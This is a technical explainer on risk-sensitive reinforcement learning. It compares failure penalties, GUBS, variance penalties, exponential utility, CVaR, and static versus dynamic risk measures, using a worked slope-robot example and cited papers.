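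*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two ways around this. One is to assign failure a finite penalty. In the paper's example, someone remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have an expensive ticket. A private jet would almost certainly get them there on time, while a regular flight with a connection is much cheaper but may arrive too late. The regular flight is the rational choice because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket.

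A fixed penalty D for entering a dead end can make a state count as worse than a dead end even though the agent might still reach the goal from it. Suppose the agent's only action there carries a penalty of ε(D + 1), for some small ε, and leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected total penalty is then D + ε. Such states can exist however large D is. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state for a penalty of D, so no state's expected total penalty can exceed D.

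Their other proposal is for cases like an ascent of Mount Everest, where the climbers may regard the penalty for death as infinite. The agent first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then picks the one with the lowest average cost over its successful runs. On the slope, such a robot takes the detour however long it is, because the detour's chance of success is 100%, compared with 95% for the shortcut.

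Kolobov and colleagues prove that for each problem there is a finite threshold above which a finite penalty D gives exactly the same optimal policies as an infinite one. Below that threshold, the penalty guarantees very little. In their example, one action has a cost of 3 and always reaches the goal, while another has a cost of 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so an agent minimizing expected cost has no reason to prefer the action that never fails.

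They know of no principled way to choose the penalty D, but found it easy to guess in practice. A penalty of 500 was high enough on all their test problems, which came from two planning competitions. The finite-penalty versions took at most a tenth of the time to solve.

Changing the penalty is also a poor way to control risk. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) points out that the relationship between the penalty and the probability of failure is unclear, and limits the probability directly. On the slope, a designer might accept a 2% risk of losing the robot on each trip. With a penalty below 300, the robot always takes the shortcut, at a risk of 5%, and with a penalty above 300, it never does. At exactly 300, any mixture of the two routes is optimal, so the reward does not favour the mixture the designer wants.

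### Crossing the river

Goal-first ranking can favour a much longer route even when it is only very slightly safer. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, illustrate this with a person who wants to cross a river. They can walk 10,000 metres upstream and cross a bridge with no risk, or walk any shorter distance and then swim. Each attempt to swim one cell across succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the current carries the swimmer one cell downstream. A waterfall at the bottom kills anyone who reaches it.

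The risk of drowning falls very fast as the swimmer starts further upstream. If the river is ten cells wide, someone who starts ten cells above the waterfall drowns about once in 630 crossings, and someone who starts twenty cells above it drowns about once in 60 million. Goal-first ranking still ranks the bridge above the swim, because the risk is more than zero.

Freire and Delgado prove that, depending on the problem, goal-first ranking can add an arbitrarily large cost for an arbitrarily small gain in safety. They argue that people should accept a slightly higher risk of failure when doing so greatly reduces the cost.

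A finite penalty allows this kind of trade, but it has to suit the problem. If one policy reaches the goal more often than another, it ranks higher under any large enough penalty. A penalty is large enough if it exceeds the safer policy's average cost divided by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of reaching the goal. But for any penalty D chosen in advance, Freire and Delgado can construct a problem where it fails, by making the safe route cost more than D and the risky one very little.

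If the robot on the slope has to take one of the two routes and the detour takes 3,000 steps instead of 30, the penalty above which it chooses the detour rises from 300 to 59,700. A penalty of 310 would make the robot take the detour on the original slope but the shortcut on this one.

They prove the same two results for discounting. An agent stuck forever in a dead end, with a penalty of 1 per step, accumulates a total discounted penalty of 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.99 works like a single penalty of 100 and γ = 0.999 like one of 1,000. For any two policies with different chances of success, a discount factor close enough to 1, together with a suitable reward for the goal, ranks the more reliable policy higher, but no single discount factor does so in every problem.

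### A bounded utility for cost

Freire and Delgado's alternative is GUBS, which stands for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". It scores each run by

U = u(C) + K if the agent reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it doesn't

C is the total cost of the run and K is a fixed bonus for reaching the goal. The function u decreases as cost rises but stays between U_min and U_max. The agent maximises the average score.

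Because u has limits, even an infinite cost can only lower the score by U_max − U_min. If K is larger than this range, every successful run scores higher than every failed one, whatever they cost. This concerns single runs, and a policy is a gamble over many possible runs, so the agent may still accept a lower chance of success to save cost. But there is a limit to how much lower. If one policy succeeds with probability P and another with a smaller probability P′, the agent can choose the less reliable one only if

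P′ / P > K / (K + U_max − U_min)

The proof uses the case most favourable to the less reliable policy, in which that policy has zero cost when it succeeds and the more reliable one has infinite cost every time. If the less reliable policy still scores lower in this case, it scores lower in every case.

Freire and Delgado compare a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. Goal-first ranking picks the first, even though its cost is 999 higher and it succeeds only one more time per hundred attempts. Under GUBS, the designer can control this tradeoff by choosing K. If u has a range of 1 and K is above 89, the agent always picks the more reliable policy, even if its cost were a million. With a smaller K, the agent may pick the lower-cost policy.

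On the slope, suppose that u(C) = e^(−0.1C), where C is the number of steps, and that a crash counts as taking infinitely many steps, so its u is 0. With K = 1, the shortcut scores 0.95 × (0.368 + 1) = 1.30 and the detour scores 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. The robot takes the shortcut until K reaches about 6. At K = 19, no route with a 95% chance of success can beat one that is certain to succeed, whether the detour takes 30 steps or 3,000. The robot will still choose the 10-step shortcut over the 30-step detour if the shortcut's crash probability is below about 1.6%.

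*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) applies this idea to a traveller who is at home at 11 a.m. and has to reach an airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998, and staying at home never succeeds. Under goal-first ranking, the traveller always leaves at once. With a suitable K, GUBS allows either departure but rules out staying at home. According to Crispino and colleagues, only one other known criterion lets the designer set such a floor at any level for all problems in advance. Penalties and discounting provide no floor above zero.

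GUBS did not give better policies on the river problem. Freire and Delgado tested it on a grid of 5 columns and 100 rows, with the person starting near the waterfall and the bridge at the far end. The route over the bridge took 201 steps. They set the chance of the current carrying the swimmer downstream to 40%, 60% or 80%, and used the same exponential u. With K = 1, GUBS guarantees only a success probability of at least 50%, but the actual probability was above 96% in all three cases.

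At 40% and 60%, GUBS, penalties and discounting all offered much the same trade-off between cost and safety. At 80%, GUBS had a lower chance of success for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the curve of u, which makes the agent risk-averse about cost. A flatter curve reduced the gap. The advantage of GUBS is that a designer can choose K without first solving the problem.

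It also requires the agent to keep track of how many steps it has taken, because 20 more steps change u less when the total is already high. With K = 1, the robot at the start of the slope takes the shortcut if it begins there. If it has already taken 20 steps to get there, the shortcut scores 0.95 × (0.050 + 1) = 0.997 and the detour 0.007 + 1 = 1.007, so it takes the detour. A policy that depends only on the robot's position can't make both choices. The designer has to add the step count to the state, which multiplies the number of states.

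In principle, this table of states could be infinite. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability in SSPs*, show that a finite table is enough when u is exponential. The optimal policy still takes a lot of memory, but they found approximate policies that needed less and performed almost as well.

All these methods require the transition probabilities, but later versions based on Q-learning do not. They keep a separate Q-value for every combination of state, action and accumulated cost, up to a maximum. Since the river behaves the same way whatever cost the swimmer has accumulated, the algorithm can use each observed move to update the values at every cost level. On a smaller river with 20 rows, the learned policies came very close to the exact solution in both cost and chance of success. In a second test, on a grid where a robot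 might vanish, one version often found higher-cost routes when K was large, because the differences between the values of its actions were too small to learn accurately.

### What published driving rewards accept

Designers often set crash penalties far too low to make an agent careful. In their audit of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues convert each penalty into a figure that people can judge, the number of kilometres per collision at which driving is worth as much as staying parked.

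Suppose that a successful 10-kilometre drive is worth 100 points, staying parked is worth 0, and a drive that ends in a crash halfway is worth −900. A car that completes nine drives for every crash breaks even. It covers nine full trips and half of a tenth, or 95 kilometres, per crash. In general, if q is the probability of success at the indifference point,

kilometres per collision = ( q / (1 − q) + 0.5 ) × length of a successful trip

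Under this reward function, driving has a higher expected return than parking for any car that averages more than 95 kilometres between crashes. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the designer would have to set the crash penalty at about 10 million points, or 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used the rates of police-reported collisions among American drivers, which were lowest at ages 50 to 60 and highest at 16 to 17. To estimate the rate for drunk teenagers, they multiplied the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds by 37, a published estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit raises the risk. The strictest of the nine reward functions allowed a crash rate 2,000 times that of drunk teenagers, or about 74,000 times that of sober drivers of the same age.

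The human figures are rough because many minor collisions are never reported to the police, but this can hardly explain so large a gap. However, the indifference point is only the highest crash rate at which driving earns as much reward as staying parked. A car trained on that reward still earns more by crashing less, so it may end up much safer than the figure suggests. The audit dates from 2021 and covers research papers, so it is not evidence about the cars now on the roads.

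Penalties may be low partly because of how researchers choose them. Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards for eight papers. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. This method favours penalties that make learning easy, which need not reflect how bad a crash is.

### Learning under a large penalty

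The proofs about thresholds concern optimal policies, but an agent in training hasn't learned an optimal policy yet. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a heavy penalty can prevent it from ever learning one. An agent that is still bad at driving learns, correctly, that driving isn't worth the risk, so it stays parked and never improves.

The same thing can happen on the slope. Suppose an untrained robot crashes at the end of the detour 30% of the time, and waiting at the start has a return of 0. With a penalty of 50, the detour's expected return is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × (−80) = 25, so the robot sets out and gets some practice. With a penalty of 310, which would make a skilled robot choose the detour over the shortcut, the expected return is −53 and the untrained robot stays where it is. Setting out would be worthwhile only if it crashed less than about 17% of the time, and it can't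 get to that level without practice.

Even when learning succeeds, a large penalty can slow it down. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for falling into lava on a small grid where agents moved at random a quarter of the time. The agents took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty was large. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can also cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommend the smallest penalty that is still large enough.

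They also note that their guarantee no longer holds when a neural network estimates the values. If the values are stored in a table, a huge negative value for a doomed state doesn't affect the estimates for safe states nearby. A network generalises from one state to another, so the same value can lower those estimates. When they wrote, it was an open question whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in this case.

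Knox and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that designers start with a better policy or raise the penalty gradually. To raise it gradually, the designer first decides the true penalty for a crash, then begins training with a much smaller one and increases it as the agent improves. On the slope, the robot could practise with a penalty of 50 until it crashed on fewer than 17% of its trips by the detour, and the designer could then raise the penalty to 310 without making the robot stop. The smaller penalties don't change which policy is optimal in the end, because the penalty finishes at its true value. In some methods, the agent adjusts the penalty itself as it learns.

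## Objectives that weigh the worst outcomes more heavily

A larger failure penalty changes the rewards, but the agent still judges each route by its average return. The designer can instead leave the rewards alone and change the *risk measure*, the rule that turns a route's possible returns into a single score. The measures in this section are *static*, meaning that they apply once, from the start of an episode, to its total return, rather than again at every step.

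On the slope, the shortcut returns 90 with probability 0.95 and −60 with probability 0.05, while the detour always returns 70. All the measures below score the detour at 70 because its return is certain. The choice therefore depends on how far each measure lowers the shortcut's score below its average return of 82.5.

### Variance penalties

The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty for spread:

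score = E[G] − β · Var[G]

E[G] is the expected return, Var[G] is the average squared distance from it, and β (beta) sets the penalty on variance. On the shortcut, an arrival is 7.5 points above the expected return and a crash is 142.5 below it, so the variance is 0.95 × 7.5² + 0.05 × 142.5² = 1,069. The shortcut scores 82.5 − 1,069β, and the robot takes the detour once β exceeds 0.0117.

Penalizing variance penalizes unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. Suppose a robot with β = 0.012 has a third route, which returns 70 like the detour but adds a bonus of 100 on one trip in twenty. This route is never worse than the detour, but the robot rejects it because its average of 75 and variance of 475 give it a score of 69.3, below the detour's 70. The same robot can even prefer a certain crash to a probable one. If the shortcut's crash probability were 90%, it would score −45 −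 0.012 × 2,025 = −69.3, whereas a certain crash scores −60.

Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*. Their agent crosses a grid, gaining 35 points if it reaches the goal and losing 35 if it enters an obstacle. Either ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point on any other step, and an episode lasts at most 35 steps. On 8% of steps, the agent makes a random move instead of the one it chose. The shortest way to the goal runs through a narrow corridor between obstacles.

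Their penalty applies to single rewards instead of the total return. At each time step, it measures how far the reward strays from the average reward at that step among the episodes still running. The researchers computed the best policies for a range of values of β:

- With low aversion, the agent takes the corridor, as a risk-neutral agent would.
- With moderate aversion, it still takes the corridor, but makes a couple of waiting moves just before the goal.
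- With high aversion, it heads straight into an obstacle.

The waiting moves don't make the corridor safer. Cacciamani and colleagues suspect that the agent waits partly because random moves delay some episodes. If the agent always entered the goal as soon as it could, some episodes would collect 35 points on the fourth step while others lost 1 point, and the penalty counts this difference as risk. Waiting gives the delayed episodes time to catch up.

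They consider the dive into the obstacle reasonable for a very risk-averse agent. Avoiding the obstacles for all 35 steps would lose 35 points anyway, and more in episodes where a random move went wrong. But for a designer who wants to keep a robot undamaged, hitting an obstacle is the worst possible result.

Cacciamani and colleagues also describe a correction that stops the agent from rejecting free gains. The agent may ignore part of any gain when it calculates the score, so an extra gain never lowers the score. On the slope, applying this correction to the total return raises the bonus route's score from 69.3 to 71.1, so the robot prefers that route to the detour.

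### Exponential utility

Another measure, known as *entropic* or exponential utility, uses the whole distribution of returns:

score = −(1/β) · log E[e^(−βG)]

The term e^(−βG) grows quickly as the return falls, so bad outcomes dominate the average inside the brackets. The logarithm converts that average back into points. When β is close to zero, the score is approximately E[G] − (β/2) · Var[G], so a mildly risk-averse agent behaves much as it would under a variance penalty. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) gives this expansion without the factor of one half.

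With β = 0.01 the shortcut scores 74.0, and with β = 0.02 it scores 56.5. The two routes have equal scores when

0.95 · e^(−90β) + 0.05 · e^(60β) = e^(−70β)

which gives β = 0.0128, or about 0.013. At that point, a crash has about seven times the weight of an arrival, relative to their probabilities. The approximation would have put the switch at 0.023, because a squared distance understates how heavily the exponential weighs an outcome as bad as the crash.

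The right β depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every reward and penalty on the slope doesn't change what a risk-neutral robot does, but it halves the β at which this robot switches, to 0.0064. So a designer who rescales the rewards to help a learning algorithm also changes how cautious the agent is, unless they adjust β to match. The weight on the variance penalty depends on the units in the same way.

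### Conditional value-at-risk

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) avoids this problem. It is the average return over the worst fraction α (alpha) of outcomes. With α = 0.05, for example, the agent looks only at the worst 5% of its trips. At α = 1 the measure is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it as

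CVaR(G) = max over z of { z − E[(z − G)⁺] / α }

Here (z − G)⁺ is the amount by which the return G falls short of a threshold z, or zero if it doesn't. The best z is the return that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest.

On the shortcut, the worst fifth of trips consists of the 5% of all trips that crash and another 15% that arrive. Its average is (0.05 × (−60) + 0.15 × 90) / 0.2 = 52.5. For any α above 0.05, the same calculation gives 90 − 7.5/α.

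| α | CVaR of the shortcut | CVaR of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.375 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.2 | 52.5 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 70 |
| 0.05 or less | −60 | 70 |

The robot prefers the detour only when α is below 0.375, so it still takes the shortcut if it judges each route by the worst half of its trips (α = 0.5).

The threshold also follows from a second definition of CVaR, which Hau and colleagues show to be equivalent. In this definition, CVaR is the lowest average return that an opponent could cause if they could make any outcome more likely by a factor of at most 1/α. On the shortcut, the opponent raises the crash probability from 5% to 5%/α. When α is 0.375, this is 13.3%, the probability at which the risk-neutral robot is indifferent between the two routes. A robot with α = 0.05 would accept the shortcut only if the true crash probability were below 0.67%.

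### The worst case

The most cautious measure ignores probabilities altogether:

score = the lowest return that has any chance of occurring

The shortcut scores −60 and the detour 70. The robot takes the detour at any crash probability above zero, even one in a billion, as many people would expect of an extremely careful machine.

Maximizing the worst-case return can lead the robot to take the route where it is more likely to crash. Suppose the detour also has a 1% chance of a crash on its last step. Its worst outcome is now −80, because the robot loses 30 points for its steps and 50 for the crash. The shortcut's worst outcome is still −60, because the robot loses fewer points for steps before it crashes. The robot therefore switches to the shortcut, where it is five times as likely to crash.

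CVaR has the same problem at very small values of α. With a 1% crash probability on the detour, the robot takes the detour when α is between about 0.012 and 0.3, and the shortcut otherwise. Below 0.012, nearly all of the trips that CVaR averages over end in a crash on either route, so the choice depends on the time lost. Making an agent more averse to risk therefore does not always make it less likely to destroy itself. Giving every crash the same total return, however long the robot travelled first, can help because the measure then can't favour early crashes.

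### Comparing routes without choosing a measure

All of these measures except the worst case require the designer to pick a number, β or α. *Stochastic dominance* is a way to compare two policies without one. For each threshold η (eta), calculate the average shortfall of a policy's return:

F₂(η) = E[(η − G)⁺]

One policy dominates another "in the second order" if its average shortfall below every threshold is no larger than the other's. Its CVaR is then at least as high at every α, including α = 1, where CVaR equals the average return.

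Neither route on the slope dominates the other. At a threshold of 70, the detour has no shortfall and the shortcut averages 6.5. At a threshold of 90, the detour falls short by 20 and the shortcut by 7.5 on average. If the shortcut's crash probability rose to 13.3% or more, the detour would dominate, and even a risk-neutral robot would have no reason to prefer the shortcut.

For many pairs of policies, neither dominates the other, so dominance alone can't tell a learning algorithm which policy to aim for. In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) look for a policy that no other policy dominates. Their algorithm finds the threshold at which a candidate policy does worst relative to the current one, then adjusts the candidate to reduce its shortfall there. If the candidate ends up clearly ahead at every threshold in a chosen range, it replaces the current policy and the search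 starts again.

Cen and colleagues tested this on a cliff-walking grid. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off the cliff, and either outcome ended the episode. The agent sometimes moved in a random direction. They adjusted the chance of a random move and the discount factor until the short route along the edge and the longer, safer route had similar expected returns. They then trained one agent with their algorithm and another with REINFORCE, a standard method that maximises average return.

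The two policies had nearly equal average returns, 0.484 and 0.479, but their return distributions clearly differed. The policy from the dominance method had a smaller average shortfall across the thresholds and fell off the cliff less often than the REINFORCE policy.

This result shows how little the average can reveal about safety, but the test was favourable because the safer route had almost the same expected return. On the slope, the detour lowers expected return by 12.5 points per trip. Both routes are undominated, so either meets the criterion, and a designer who wants the detour still has to specify how much return to give up for safety.

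### How training discards the successes

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows how an agent with the right objective, in this case CVaR, can still fail to learn the right policy.

Many agents learn by *policy gradient*. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm then changes the policy slightly to make actions from high-return episodes more likely. The usual version for CVaR keeps only the worst fraction α of each batch and weights each kept episode by R − q, where R is the episode's return and q is the highest return among those kept. These weights are zero or negative, so the algorithm makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely.

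With α = 0.05 and a batch of 400 episodes, a method that learns only from the worst α fraction uses 20 episodes and discards 380. This wastes data and, more seriously, discards the agent's successes. Early in training, an agent fails often and for many reasons, so the worst 20 episodes contain many kinds of failure, and any episode in which it happened to find a safe route is among the 380 discarded. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

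Learning can stop altogether if the worst episodes all have the same return. R then equals q for each of them, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. The next batch will probably look the same. Greenberg and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of escape. If a fraction b of episodes share the lowest return, and b is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n training steps is at most

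n · e^(−2N(b − α)²)

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With α = 0.05, b = 0.25 and N = 400, the agent has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping within a million steps.

In their Guarded Maze, the agent starts at a random point in the lower half of a maze. It earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step for up to 32 steps. A short path to the target crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. The guard deducts a random number of points, which averages 32 and is sometimes much higher. A longer path avoids the zone. The short path has the best average return, because the expected deduction is only 6.4 points, but the long path has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

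The standard CVaR method never learned the long path. The agent sometimes took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes were ever among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst episodes had reached neither the guard nor the target, so they all had a return of −32 and the algorithm had nothing to learn from. Larger batches don't help because their worst 5% looks much the same. Starting from a policy trained on average return doesn't help either, because that policy already tends to take the short path.

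Greenberg and colleagues solve this with two changes, which they combine in an algorithm called CeSoR:

- **A gradual risk level.** Training starts with α = 1, so the algorithm learns from all the episodes, and α then falls steadily until it reaches its target 80% of the way through.
- **Harder conditions.** The simulator produces more of the conditions that lead to bad returns, such as guards with high fees. The algorithm gives these episodes less weight to correct for how often they appear.

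In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when training combined the gradual risk level with the harder conditions. With the gradual risk level alone, it saw the long path succeed but learned the short one, because it was close to risk-neutral early in training. With the harder conditions alone, it was as blind to success as before.

They also tested CeSoR on a simulated car that has to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds without colliding. The driver brakes hard in only 0.2% of actions. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of drives by 28% compared with the other methods. Its car stayed farther back and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral car had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral one even on CVaR, the measure it was meant to improve.

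The remedy requires some control over the training conditions. This is easy in a simulator, where the designer can place a guard at will. It is much harder with a physical robot, and impossible if nobody knows which conditions are dangerous.

### Why CVaR resists step-by-step solution

CVaR is hard to optimise even when every probability is known, because the principle of optimality behind the Bellman equation does not generally hold for it when α stays fixed.

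Suppose a robot with α = 0.3 has a 50% chance of meeting a storm before it reaches the slope, and loses 200 points if it does. A trip with a storm then returns at most −110, and one without a storm returns at least −60, so the worst 30% of all trips are the worst 60% of the stormy ones. A robot planning from the start should therefore compare the routes after a storm at α = 0.6, where the shortcut scores 77.5 and the detour 70. It should take the shortcut.

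If the robot compares the routes at α = 0.3 after a storm without taking the storm into account, the shortcut scores 65 and the robot takes the detour. This contradicts the plan that was best at the outset, which was to take the shortcut after a storm. Over all trips, that plan has a CVaR of −122.5 at α = 0.3, compared with −130 if the robot takes the detour after a storm.

One apparent solution is to update α along the way, as in the change from 0.3 to 0.6. For a fixed policy, Hau and colleagues confirm that this works exactly. If the agent first enters one of several states s with probabilities p(s), then

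CVaR at level α = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) · [CVaR from s at level α · ζ(s)/p(s)]

Here ζ(s) (zeta) is the share of the worst trips that pass through state s. In the storm example, all of them pass through the storm, so ζ = 1. With p = 0.5, the new level is 0.3 × 1/0.5 = 0.6. Taking the minimum over every possible split identifies the worst trips.

In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned this formula into an algorithm for finding the best policy. The agent keeps its current risk level as part of the state and picks the best action for each level. The method became popular, partly because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to store in a table. A single table also seemed to provide the best policy for every starting α. Other researchers built on the method, and some applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

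Hau and colleagues show that the algorithm can choose the wrong policy, however finely the table divides the risk levels. In their example, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it simply receives 200. In the other it has three options:

- a certain return of 0;
- a moderate gamble that averages 50;
- a high-stakes gamble with a better average but much worse losses.

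The best choice is the moderate gamble. The worst half of all runs are then those that start in the second state, and they average 50. The algorithm instead rates the certain 0 and the high-stakes gamble as equally good and predicts a CVaR of 100. The true CVaR of either is 0. With the certain 0, for instance, the worst half of all runs return 0. Hau and colleagues also show that the loss from such a mistake can be arbitrarily large.

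*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces the error to risk levels that contradict each other. In the second state, the policy it examines takes the certain 0 if its risk level there is 0.5 or lower, and the high-stakes gamble otherwise. If the worst runs are split evenly between the two starting states, the level stays at 0.5, so the agent takes the certain 0, and the average of 0 and 200 is 100.

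All the worst runs start in the second state. To count them correctly, the minimum would have to put all its weight on that state, which raises the risk level there to 1. But at level 1 the policy takes the high-stakes gamble, which has a high average, so the algorithm rejects this split as harmless. When the agent actually runs, its level is 0.5 and it takes the certain 0, so the algorithm has rejected the correct split because of an action the agent never takes.

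The algorithm swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum. The true problem is to choose a policy first and then find its worst runs, but the algorithm lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the worst runs are split. Godbout and Durand prove that, as a result, the predicted value of a policy is never below its true CVaR but can be above it. This error is serious in a method meant for safety because a policy may look safer than it is.

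They also prove that in some problems no single table gives the best policy for every starting α. In the same example, the best action in the second state is the certain 0 when α starts at 0.25, the moderate gamble when it starts at 0.5, and the high-stakes gamble when it starts at 0.75. The risk level on arrival is 0.5 in all three cases, so a policy that depends only on the state and this level must act the same way in each. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution.

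### Methods that remain sound

Hau and colleagues point out that the failure doesn't affect methods that keep track of the reward so far. These methods use the first definition of CVaR, with its threshold z. Once z is fixed, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below z. This is an ordinary expected value, so the Bellman equation applies again, as long as the state includes the total reward so far. The designer solves the problem for many values of z and keeps the best solution.

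In the storm example, the best threshold is −110. After a storm the robot has −200 points, so arriving by the shortcut brings its total to the threshold, while a crash leaves it 150 points short. The shortcut's expected shortfall is therefore 0.05 × 150 = 7.5. The detour always falls 20 points short, so the robot takes the shortcut. Storms happen half the time, so the CVaR is −110 − (0.5 × 7.5)/0.3 = −122.5, as before.

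The extra information makes the table of states much larger, as the step count does in GUBS, and the reward so far has no fixed limits. The calculation also has to start again for each α. Godbout and Durand therefore still see practical appeal in risk levels, and hope their analysis will lead to a corrected method for a single starting α.

Policy gradient methods such as CeSoR also avoid the error. They rank complete episodes by the returns the agent received, so they don't need to split CVaR into steps. They can still get stuck on a poor policy, and a policy whose only input is the robot's position may be unable to produce the best behavior.

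Exponential utility is easier to handle because past losses don't change which action is best. Since e^(−β(x + y)) equals e^(−βx) · e^(−βy), a past loss multiplies the terms for all the available actions by the same factor. A robot with this objective makes the same choice on the slope whether or not it has been through a storm. If rewards aren't discounted, it can plan backwards from the end of the episode without recording past rewards.

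Hau and colleagues prove that updating the risk level does work for *value-at-risk*, which is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction α of outcomes rather than the average within that fraction. But this measure is a poor guide for the robot on the slope. At any α of 0.05 or more, the shortcut's value-at-risk is at least 90, so the robot takes the shortcut, and would do so even if the penalty for a crash were a million points.

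## Measuring risk at every step: an underwater robot that may be destroyed

Static CVaR is hard to optimise because it applies to the total return of an episode, which doesn't split neatly into steps. *Dynamic* risk measures avoid this difficulty by applying at every step. The designer keeps the Bellman equation but replaces the average over next states with a risk measure ρ (rho):

Q(s, a) = ρ[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

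Action a can lead to several next states s′, so the quantity in brackets has several possible values, and ρ turns them into one score. If ρ is the average, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation. Andrzej Ruszczyński introduced the approach in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Patel and Ruszczyński use it to train their simulated underwater robot, which has to deliver data before being destroyed.

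An agent with this objective can plan backwards from the end of the task. Its best action depends only on its current state, so it doesn't need a record of past rewards.

### When chance enters more than once

On the slope, the dynamic and static versions of a risk measure give the same result, because the only random step is the last one on the shortcut. A robot using CVaR still switches to the detour when α falls below 0.375.

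The two versions can disagree when chance enters more than once. Suppose the robot slips near the end of the shortcut with probability 20%, and a robot that slips fails to catch itself with probability 25%. The crash probability is still 5% and the returns are still 90 and −60, so static CVaR at α = 0.5 still scores the shortcut at 75. Dynamic CVaR works backwards:

- After a slip, the worst half of outcomes is half crashes and half arrivals, which average 15.
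- Before the slip, the worst half of outcomes is 40% slips, worth 15 each, and 60% safe arrivals, worth 90 each. The average is 60.

The robot now takes the detour, although the probabilities of the shortcut's returns have not changed. Each stage doubled the probability of the bad outcome, so a crash counts at four times its true probability.

In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian report that managers told them they feared "overly conservative" assessments for this reason. They also point out that compounding doesn't always make a measure more cautious. If the shortcut had two ledges, each with a 2.5% chance of a crash, static CVaR at α = 0.05 would give a crash a weight of about 99%. Dynamic CVaR would give it a total weight of only 75%, because it would raise the chance of a crash to 50% at each ledge.

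In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) point out that the dynamic score also depends on how often the agent makes decisions. Exponential utility is an exception because, without discounting, it gives the same score whether the designer applies it once or at every step.

### Time consistency

The argument for dynamic risk is that it keeps an agent from contradicting its own plans. A risk measure is *time consistent* if, whenever two plans earn the same reward now and one scores at least as well as the other in every possible next state, that plan also scores at least as well now.

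Static CVaR can violate this. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example with α = 2/3, and the following one is similar. Suppose a robot reaches one of two places with equal probability. In one place its return is −10, 10 or 10, and in the other it is −20, 20 or 20, with each of the three equally likely. The worst two-thirds of outcomes average zero in either place. At the start, the worst two-thirds of all six outcomes are −20, −10, 10 and 10, which average −2.5. A robot that accepts only plans with a CVaR of zero or more would therefore reject this plan at the start but accept it after reaching either place.

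*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2026) restates the result that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent risk measure consists of one-step measures nested inside one another, as in the equation above.

In the earlier storm example, the best static plan takes the shortcut after a storm, whereas a dynamic robot plans the detour from the outset and sticks to it. This consistency would lose 7.5 points for a designer whose real concern is the worst 30% of trips.

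Majumdar and Pavone recommend dynamic measures for robots but concede that the resulting scores are harder to interpret than static CVaR, which is simply an average over the worst trips.

### What makes a risk measure coherent

The step-by-step equation works with many risk measures, but some of them lead to strange choices. In finance, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone explain them for robots by imagining an agency that asks each owner for a deposit to cover whatever costs the robot may cause:

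- **Monotonicity.** If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- **Translation.** A fixed extra cost of 100 raises the deposit by 100.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Convexity.** Spreading risk never increases it. Together with homogeneity, this means that the deposit for two robots is at most the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other does badly.

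The average, the worst case and CVaR have all four properties. Exponential utility lacks homogeneity, so how cautious it makes the robot depends on the units of the reward. Value-at-risk lacks convexity. A variance penalty lacks monotonicity, so it can make the robot reject a free bonus.

Majumdar and Pavone are unsure whether convexity matters for every task. For example, a humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning over and another for looking away from its target, and it can't separate the task of staying upright from the task of watching the target.

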